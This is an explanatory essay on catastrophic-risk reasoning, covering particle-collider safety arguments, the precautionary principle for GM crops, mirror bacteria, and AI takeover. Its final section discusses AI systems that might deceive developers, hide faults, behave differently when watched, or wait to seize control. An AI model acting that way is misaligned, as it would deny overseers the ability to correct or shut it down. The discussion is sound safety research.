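Every estimate so far depends on an argument, and the argument itself may be wrong. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for this. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

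P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the chance of X if A is true. A safety report provides only P(X|A). Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X|A) to zero, which is why Bethe's certainty about ignition doesn't quite settle the matter.

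Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total risk is 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. This is about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Calculating a lower probability of disaster therefore barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Replacing one in a billion with 10^-40 in the example lowers the total by only about 0.1%.

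A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

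To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the theory, the model that applies it and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. At Castle Bravo, the flaw was in the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed Kelvin's error or the one at Castle Bravo.

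### How could anyone know the last number?

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table varies only this number and keeps the rest of the example fixed. It uses a world population of 6.5 billion, as Ord and colleagues did.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
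| 1 in 10 | 100 in a million | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea how likely the LHC would be to cause a catastrophe if the argument for its safety were flawed, so they calculate how low that probability would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability must be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume such a low value without a good reason.

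A physicist could reply that a flawed argument often has a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the case for RHIC's safety, but their correction still gave a very low risk. A disaster would also require several unlikely things to be true. Kent lists five conditions for a strangelet catastrophe and considers the last two plausible if the first three hold. The first three are that stable strange matter exists, that it can carry a negative charge, and that RHIC can make it. Someone who gives each of these a one-in-ten chance gets one in 1,000 overall, but those chances are guesses. The formula can't replace this judgement, but it shows which judgement matters most.

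*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough expert judgements of this kind on the grounds that doing nothing is also a choice, and people who must decide have nothing better to use. This defence is stronger when waiting is more harmful. In 1945 the scientists believed the bomb could affect the war they were in, whereas a delay at RHIC would mainly have postponed some physics experiments.

Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. Uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower a risk as well as raise it, but a stated risk of one in a billion has very little room to fall. Even if their own paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in their example is still about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure.

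Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid every action just because nobody can prove that, for example, dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they reason, holding the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is a less clear case because physicists have described specific mechanisms for a catastrophe, even if they consider them very unlikely.

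### Several arguments and outside review

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. Suppose two independent arguments each give a risk of one in a billion, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, which lowers the total risk in the earlier example from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a single mistake undermines both, the total rises to about 100 in a billion. A shared assumption can make both arguments fail together, just as a shared basement can make a reactor's backup generators fail together.

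The three layers in Giddings and Mangano's case illustrate this approach well, but they aren't fully independent, since all of them use established physics. Kent makes the same point about the strangelet studies, whose limits based on the Moon and stars still depend on theoretical assumptions.

Ord and colleagues also recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations independently. They endorse an earlier proposal to divide the reviewers into a blue team, which tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real. Kent suggests that RHIC could have run limited experiments to test the relevant physics before starting the full programme. Such experiments can show that the theory makes wrong predictions, though they can't reveal a small version of the disaster.

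### Deciding in advance what risk to accept

Kent mainly proposes that society should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual one. The analysis should then take place long before the experiment and include experts who have no stake in it. He proposed this because physicists at RHIC had estimated the risk and then decided for themselves that their estimates were reassuring.

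Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC had less than a two-in-100-million chance of destroying the Earth over its planned ten years. They called this a safe limit and said the machine could safely run for 500 million years. But at the highest risk their limit allows, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Wit Busza and colleagues at first described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they withdrew them and said the theoretical arguments were convincing without these limits. According to Kent, the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get it approved again.

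Kent multiplied the limits by a population of 6 billion to get expected deaths. The limit from Dar and colleagues allows up to 120, and the most cautious limit in Busza and colleagues' revised paper allows up to 60,000. Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as a certain loss of the expected number of lives. He doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

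These limits are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But an upper bound is reassuring on its own only if people would accept a risk that high.

To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British rules for storing nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives about 10^-15 per year, a thousand times stricter than the figure Tegmark and Bostrom called reassuringly small. If future generations count equally, Kent's rough calculation gives 10^-22.

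Proving that an experiment meets a limit this strict may be impossible. Even if the chance of catastrophe were only one in a million when all the safety arguments are flawed, the chance of them all being flawed would have to be no more than one in a billion to meet the 10^-15 limit. Three fully independent arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, would just achieve this, but arguments in physics are rarely that independent. Kent accepts that strict limits could delay or prevent some valuable experiments, and that discoveries might save enough lives to justify a small risk. But he says that physicists should then argue openly for the benefits instead of calling the risk negligible.

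Some people argue that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than natural risks, such as the roughly one-in-100-million chance per year that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. But people can avoid the risk from an experiment by not running it, which is not true of all natural risks.

Physicists have begun to do some of the analysis earlier. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the black-hole study for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They again used white dwarfs and neutron stars, and ruled out stable charged black holes. Kent's proposal would also require the governments that pay for such a machine to agree on an acceptable risk before they approve it.

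## Genetically modified crops and mirror bacteria: when to refuse a technology

Kent's proposal assumes that people can accept some tiny risk of destroying the world. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that for some technologies no such risk is acceptable. If an action could cause worldwide ruin, they write, people should refuse it, without weighing its costs against its benefits, until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action.

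Other versions of the precautionary principle are weaker. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective" measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government that follows this version can still consider the cost of each measure.

### Harm and ruin

Taleb and his co-authors intend their rule for rare cases. They contrast risks that call for ordinary management with risks of ruin, mainly on these points:

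| Ordinary risk management | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Harm stays in one place | Ruin spreads through the whole system |
| People can recover | The damage is irreversible |
| Failures are independent | Failures are connected |
| Thin tails: many small losses make up the total | Fat tails: the largest loss dominates the total |
| People learn from evidence of past harm | People act before there is any evidence of harm |
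| Weigh costs and benefits | Avoid at all costs |

Taleb and colleagues apply the rule only to hazards whose harm can spread through the whole system and whose losses have heavy, or "fat," tails. Car crashes meet neither condition. Small-scale nuclear power doesn't meet the first, because an accident does most of its damage in one region, so they accept cost-benefit analysis for it. They would apply the rule if nuclear power grew large enough to threaten the whole world.

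The two conditions are related, because in a connected system one failure can set off others, as it did among banks in 2008. Connections can therefore turn thin tails into fat ones. If many cars share the same software, for example, one fault can crash many of them at once.

### Taking a small risk many times

A society that accepts a 0.1% chance of ruin once will almost certainly survive. If it accepts that risk 1,000 times, its chance of surviving is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in 10,000 risk, which takes about ten times as many exposures to reach the same cumulative risk. No constant risk of ruin, however small, is safe to repeat forever. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

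An average over many people can hide this danger. Suppose 1,000 people each start with $100 and bet everything they have ten times in a row. Each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, so on average it gains 20%. After ten rounds the average person has $619, but about six people have $102,400 each and the rest have nothing. The average is useful to a group that has agreed to share its winnings, but a single gambler who relied on it would be badly misled, because he must win all ten rounds and has a 99.4% chance of going broke. Humanity is in the gambler's position, since it has no one to share with after a ruinous bet.

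The claim that ruin is inevitable fails if the risk falls fast enough. If a society halves the risk each time, starting from 0.1%, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however many times it takes the risk. The fire insurer with growing reserves was in a similar position, with only about a one-in-ten chance of ever going bankrupt. A risk that people take only once doesn't accumulate. Taleb and colleagues answer that one-off risks rarely stay that way, because the reasoning that justified the first also justifies the next. This is a good reason to limit the total risk from all such decisions, but it doesn't show that people must refuse every one.

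Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Taken literally, this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-two chance.

### The case against modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered directly. They see two ways for harm to spread worldwide. The crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then fully remove the new genes. A great many people also eat them, since almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified by 2014. Planting one variety over huge areas adds to the danger because the whole crop shares any weakness, as potatoes did in the nineteenth-century famine.

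Farmers have always changed their crops by selective breeding, which Taleb and colleagues consider much safer than genetic engineering. A bad variety bred this way tends to die out locally before it can spread, but a seed company can make an engineered variety a large part of the world's crop before anyone knows its long-term effects.

None of this identifies a specific way GM crops could ruin the world, but Taleb and colleagues don't think they need one. They argue that analysts can tell whether a harm could spread everywhere by studying how connected the system is, without knowing what the harm would be.

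When a reader asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about the paper, he agreed that risks that could strike everyone at once deserve different treatment from risks such as car crashes, though he is wary of arguments about the burden of proof. Commenters on his blog were more critical. One complained that the paper never clearly defines "systemic", and another said it offers no method for deciding which risks qualify. A third argued that if the rule forbids any chance of worldwide ruin, however small, governments would have to shut down the Large Hadron Collider and most fossil-fuel power plants.

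Taleb and colleagues set a lower limit on what their rule covers. They say it would not forbid someone to scratch their nose in case that set off a chain of events that ended life on Earth. They argue that nature has made trillions of small changes over billions of years and life has survived. But this argument is subject to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described for particle colliders.

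When critics ask whether they are biologists, Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody asks an expert on roulette odds to be a carpenter. One of Gelman's commenters sensibly replied that knowing how the wheel was built helps you judge whether it is fair. Probability theory can show what follows from repeatedly taking a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, but people need biologists to find out whether a particular crop carries that chance or none at all.

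### What refusing the crops would cost

Refusal also means giving up benefits. Commenters on Gelman's blog cited a review by Klümper and Qaim, which found that GM crops had on average reduced pesticide use by 37%, increased yields by 22% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. One commenter doubted that the benefits had to be bounded if the harms could be infinite. Another imagined GM crops saving bees from extinction, in which case refusing the crops would cause an irreversible loss.

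Taleb and colleagues compare using GM crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and point out that the United States turns more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. Instead of golden rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, they suggest adding vitamins to ordinary food. This answer is reasonable where a safer alternative exists and people will adopt it, but it doesn't help a government whose options all carry some risk of ruin.

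They also dispute the pesticide figures. Weeds have evolved resistance to the herbicides used on some GM crops, so farmers spray more. Some crops produce their own insecticide, so people might eat more of it even if farmers spray less. These could be real problems, but as another commenter observed, they have nothing to do with ruin. Farmers and regulators can deal with resistant weeds as they appear, through iterative improvement.

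A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, although it described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem for farming.

About 30 years of large-scale planting without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, like the decades without an accidental nuclear war. With 95% confidence, it rules out only a constant risk above about 9.5% a year. The main crops' heavy dependence on people is a better reason for confidence. Corn doesn't spread unless farmers sow it, and a government that discovered a serious fault could stop them from planting it. Genes that had passed into wild plants might be impossible to remove, but that would be far less severe than worldwide ruin.

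International policy on engineered organisms is also less absolute than the rule Taleb and colleagues propose. In *Synthetic biology* (2026), the scientific advisers to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended applying a precautionary approach case by case and considering benefits as well as harms.

### A warning from scientists who had hoped to build mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take between ten and thirty years, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

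*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. It didn't call for an end to research on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group behind the article and its 300-page technical report includes two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. It also includes George Church, John Glass and Craig Venter, who had spent decades working on synthetic life. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life. The group wrote that they had begun as sceptics and become "deeply concerned", the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported.

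Their main fear is that the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not work against mirror bacteria. Immune systems and many of the natural enemies of bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. An escaped mirror bacterium might cause untreatable infections in people, animals and plants, and permanently damage ecosystems. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass said that none of the group could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

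The warning is more credible because several of these scientists gave up their own goals to make it. But they have no mirror organism to study, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Nobody has a number that shows mirror bacteria to be safe or dangerous, whereas the physicists who worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere could calculate that it fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

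### What the critics dispute

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. He also thought it was too early to raise the alarm. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also says such a bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, but reports the group's view that a robust one might thrive anyway.

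The most detailed dissent comes from Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in China. Zhu (2025) argues in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far beyond the reach of present science and that a moratorium on basic research would be premature. If governments restricted research because of such a distant possibility, Zhu argues, they would also have to restrict it across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. Mirror molecules could also be useful. They break down slowly and provoke milder immune reactions, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, and mirror versions of some enzymes might help break down plastic waste.

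Zhu nevertheless agrees that a ban on creating dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial". The disagreement is mostly about when to restrict the research that could lead to them. Zhu proposes waiting until someone builds an ordinary living cell from its component parts. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, governments would still have time to act, and they would know more by then.

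Both sides have something at stake, though that is not evidence of who is right about the biology. Broad restrictions could harm Zhu's research, and some of the people who signed the warning now work with a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to prevent mirror life.

### What governments and scientific bodies had decided by late 2026

Participants at the Spirit of Asilomar, a 2025 biotechnology conference, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The article quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert,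 who was disappointed that the warning had not led to an immediate moratorium.

In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit based in Washington, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association reaffirmed in a joint statement that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI 2026). The World Health Organization published an explainer on the risks the same month. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, according to UNU, the UN's university. The British government promised to work on the problem, including through international talks (GCBR Organization Updates 2026).

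These statements are not binding. The United States took a firmer step with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, and it explicitly covers the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

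The policy leaves large gaps. It doesn't prohibit privately funded research, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that a prohibition would take new legislation. Most purely computational work also remains legal. Outside the United States, the policy affects only research that receives U.S. funding.

In July 2026, RAND, which published the driverless-car calculation, proposed a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, RAND's researchers argue that once a viable organism exists, it may be too late to watch the consequences and correct mistakes.

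### Why mirror bacteria are easier to refuse

If Taleb and colleagues are right about GM crops, their rule would also forbid mirror bacteria for the same reason. But the case against mirror bacteria is much stronger, largely because of differences that don't matter under their rule.

Scientists can explain how a mirror bacterium might escape and cause a global disaster because natural defences fail to stop it. For GM crops, Taleb and colleagues rely on the general point that the food system is connected. The difference matters when the argument itself might be wrong. Doubt about the argument that colliders are safe could make a tiny estimated risk a thousand times larger, but doubt about an argument for danger lowers the risk only in proportion. Someone who thinks the warning about mirror bacteria has a 90% chance of being wrong should still worry about a tenth of the risk it describes.

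Researchers have decades of experience with GM crops and can keep testing them. They can study mirror molecules too, but they can't observe a mirror bacterium in nature without risking the disaster they want to rule out.

Refusing mirror bacteria would also mean giving up far less than refusing GM crops. The drugs that Zhu hopes for are molecules, and making them doesn't require a living mirror cell, although one might make production easier. Adamala told *Nature* that pursuing mirror life is not worth the risk, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. Mirror bacteria don't exist and by most accounts would bring little benefit, whereas GM crops already fill most American cornfields.

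Keeping the refusal in force may be harder. A few members of the group behind the warning argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint won't be enough, because once the technology is feasible, nobody may be able to stop a determined bad actor. Even careful laboratories could let the bacteria escape by accident. If 100 laboratories kept mirror bacteria and each had a 0.1% chance per year of letting them escape, the chance of at least one escape within ten years would be 63%.

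The arithmetic of repeated exposure is most useful here. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms safely contained. A regulator who judged each such promise separately might find every one acceptable and still allow a large total risk. A flat ban avoids this. People can weigh the risks and benefits once for the whole class of organisms, without treating the possible harm as infinite, and then refuse to reopen the question for each applicant. The American funding ban has a similar rationale, that for some research the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks.

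A ban can still be too broad. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious-disease experts say that the American restrictions, most of which have nothing to do with mirror life, could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Zhu's checkpoint would protect more research, but it is safe only if governments can agree on rules and enforce them after the first ordinary synthetic cell is made and before the first mirror cell is. Nobody knows how much time they would have, and The Straits Times reports that advances in artificial intelligence and synthetic biology are bringing mirror life closer. Governments could reduce the risk of acting too late by writing the rules now and having them take effect automatically at the checkpoint.

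## AI takeover: a failure that may allow no second attempt

Governments can still prevent anyone from making mirror bacteria, but people already send AI language models billions of queries a day. Most of the models' mistakes are like the corner cases of driverless cars in that each does limited harm and developers can correct the model afterwards. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over the world against people's will. People could no longer retrain them or switch them off, so iterative improvement would end.

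### When average performance is enough

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, tried to isolate the part of this problem that continued retraining can solve. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

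Suppose a company's AI system answers customers' letters, and a new product prompts questions that were not in its training data. It answers badly until the company retrains it on the new letters. This change in inputs is called distribution shift, and the only harm to the company is the mistakes made before the retraining. The developers need a good way to score answers, but they don't have to foresee every question.

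The stakes are low only if everyday mistakes do little harm and AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources quickly. If they try, people must have time to retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano's formal version describes an AI that makes T decisions in a row, and uses three quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned AI at every later step.
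- ρ (rho) is the most that a single output can change this utility.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the AI on what happened.

The low-stakes goal is for total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant times ρk√T. This shortfall is the sum, over all steps, of the utility lost by giving the actual output instead of the aligned one. For a simple class of problems called convex, standard training methods keep such a sum from growing faster than √T. Neural networks are not in that class, so Christiano could only argue informally that the same should hold for them. His main reason was that any weakness in the training method would also limit the aligned model used for comparison.

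Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose no output can do more than $10,000 of damage, developers retrain after every decision, and the constant is 1. Over a billion decisions, the formula allows a total shortfall of about $316M, or 32 cents per decision. Over a trillion decisions, it allows one cent per decision. A retraining delay of 1,000 decisions makes each of these shortfalls 1,000 times larger, so slow retraining can turn a low-stakes situation into a high-stakes one.

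### When one decision can end correction

A high-stakes decision could cause an unacceptable and irreversible loss, either alone or with a few others. For such a decision, ρ in Christiano's formula is as large as everything people could lose, so the guarantee is useless. Good behavior at every later step can't make up for an output that has already destroyed what people cared about.

Suppose an AI system makes a billion decisions and gets one in a million wrong, for a total of about 1,000 errors. If each error costs $10,000, the total is $10M, or one cent per decision, and many businesses would accept that. Now suppose each error also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all further correction impossible. The error rate is the same, but the chance of at least one such irreversible error is about 63%.

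The table shows how much retraining helps if it halves the error rate after every 100 million decisions.

| Over a billion decisions | No retraining | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost if every error is bounded at $10,000 | $10M | $2M |
| Chance of an irreversible error, if retraining makes these errors rarer too | 63% | 18% |
| Chance of an irreversible error, if these errors have separate causes | 63% | 63% |

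Retraining on ordinary errors therefore protects against the irreversible one only if both kinds of error share causes. Even then, an 18% chance is far too high for an irreversible loss. To bring it down to 1%, developers would need to reduce irreversible errors to about one in 100 billion decisions. To show this with 95% confidence by the method Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, they would have to observe about 300 billion decisions without such an error.

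The example also assumes that errors occur at random. An AI that wanted to take over would wait until it was likely to succeed, so its record over the previous billion decisions could be perfect.

### How the cycle of testing and fixing breaks

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that people will probably survive the arrival of powerful AI if they can see what is wrong with an AI system and fix it, so safety research should concentrate on cases where they can't. Two such cases were already well known. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that its design has to be right the first time, or an AI might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth added some less dramatic cases.

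People can hide problems instead of solving them. For example, a software executive might pay developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. If the developers stop their programs from reporting errors, the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This removes faults that the raters notice but favours faults that they overlook, which can happen even if the AI is weak and does not intend to deceive anyone.

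Large organisations hide problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. He thereby concedes that hidden problems usually cause bounded losses. They become existential only when the system that contains them is powerful enough.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, and the design works as promised. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator doesn't prompt them to. Even a correct warning may be useless to someone who can't check it. A medieval lord who watched an enemy make gunpowder, and heard two AI advisers disagree about what the powder does, wouldn't know enough chemistry to tell which was right.

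The third difficulty is that trial and error improves whatever people measure, which may not be what they want. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, a campaigner can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would create the society Bob wants. Police can likewise reduce reported crime without preventing any crime. The harm from pursuing a measure in place of the real goal may build up gradually, without a decisive moment.

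These arguments explain how testing can fail but don't show how often it would. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage that took decades to become clear. Governments eventually phased it out. A hidden problem delays correction, but it leads to ruin only if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone discovers the problem.

### The first critical try

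Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI is capable of taking over. If they fail, he says, nobody will be able to try again. This is Bostrom's objection to trial and error, applied to a single technology.

Christiano agrees with this but rejects the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses with it. Researchers can build small-scale examples of misaligned AI and test their methods on them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's internal workings that no one can yet meet. But nothing in the real world forces them to solve the problem before they go on, or shows them which small-scale example is the right one. Christiano therefore thinks having one critical try makes the problem much harder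 for institutions but not so much harder for science.

In experiments of this kind, researchers still improve by iteration, but they learn from a test bed instead of from failures in public use, so they don't need a disaster first. Their conclusions hold only if the test bed resembles the real danger.

The risk may also be spread over many models rather than concentrated in a single critical try. Several companies could build a series of models, each slightly more able to take over than the one before. Developers would have more opportunities to notice trouble, but also more opportunities to fail. If twenty models in a row could take over and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 18%.

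### Is takeover a corner case at all?

In the discussion beneath *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, Rohin Shah expected AI systems to make foolish mistakes, some perhaps bad enough to cost lives. But Shah thought that people could eliminate the risk of an AI competently working against them, which didn't look like a long-tail problem. The argument has three steps:

1. It is very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake or by random exploration, so people need to worry only about an AI that is trying to cause one.
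2. Such an AI would have to generalise very well, because it would have no past existential catastrophe to learn from.
3. An AI that generalises so well would also cope with unusual situations, or at least learn to cope as it met them.

Shah raised the main objection to this argument, that an AI's abilities might generalise well while its goals did not. Shah found this plausible but didn't think corner cases made it more likely. People can usually explain a task to another person, who then makes few mistakes or knows when the risk of one is too high. A capable AI would presumably have the same general knowledge and reasoning.

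Wentworth answered by considering an AI with unlimited data and computing power. It could predict the world as well as anything can, but someone would still have to tell it what people want. If those instructions specified the wrong thing in some corner cases, no amount of intelligence would correct them. Even so, Wentworth put the chance that highly capable AI would be aligned by default at 20% or more. Shah agreed that nobody could count on this and that the stakes justified working on the problem.

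Shah seems right about the type of failure. A takeover would come from a bad goal, which every copy of a model could share, rather than from one of Wentworth's trillion interactions between subsystems. Developers would have only one fault to find, but an AI with that fault would have a reason to hide it.

### Could careful iteration succeed?

Harms (2025) answers Wentworth's essay point by point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. Harms agrees that trying to build a superintelligence by trial and error would be reckless and would probably fail. Harms and Wentworth disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

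Harms imagines an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. It is already fairly corrigible, which means it accepts correction and shutdown and helps people find its faults. Its developers read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and control how many copies run. Harms asks whether they could improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible.

Harms argues that careful developers could notice a sudden gain in ability and stop. They could also reward the AI for reporting its own faults, so that it would work against hidden problems. Philosophers and researchers could examine the AI's ideas about corrigibility without talking to it directly, which would give it less chance to persuade them of something false.

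Harms roughly estimates the chance that each danger would lead to disaster: 25% for a jump in ability, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about the goal. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. This assumes the dangers are independent. If a team that avoided one was more likely to avoid the others, the chance could be as high as 30%, but the remaining 70% chance of disaster would still be a strong reason not to build the machine.

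Wentworth objected that training can reward an AI for producing text that looks like an honest search for its own faults, but can't directly reward the search itself. Faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms compared this with teaching algebra. A teacher never sees a student's understanding directly, but a student who passes harder and more varied tests with the teacher out of the room probably knows algebra.

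Wentworth replied that people who rely on indirect measures usually misunderstand what they are measuring, and would do better to ignore those measures. This seems too strong, since nuclear engineers have learned much from accident precursors. But an AI, unlike a leaking valve, may behave differently when it is being watched.

### Measuring behaviour too rare to see

Developers usually search for inputs that cause dangerous behaviour, then train the model to respond differently to them. The search can fail if such inputs are extremely rare. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it.

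Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active on a given input is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. Reactor engineers multiply probabilities in the same way, and both kinds of estimate can be far too low when the events share a cause. If a single circumstance activates all 20 features once in a billion inputs, the true probability is at least 10^-9, which is 10^31 times the estimate. An AI's decision to act against people could be such a circumstance.

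The Alignment Research Center hopes that even a rough estimate of a model's chance of catastrophic behaviour would expose a deceptive model. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, so its chance should be much higher than an honest model's. But the method needs a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), by two of the center's researchers, tested several methods on small models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) given random text of a certain type. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only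 65,536 times, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the token even once.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more common, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for this. Another method recorded the model's internal states, split each into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent. With this method, 65,536 states yield about 4.3 billion combinations. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling, and it didn't need to find an input that produced the rare output.

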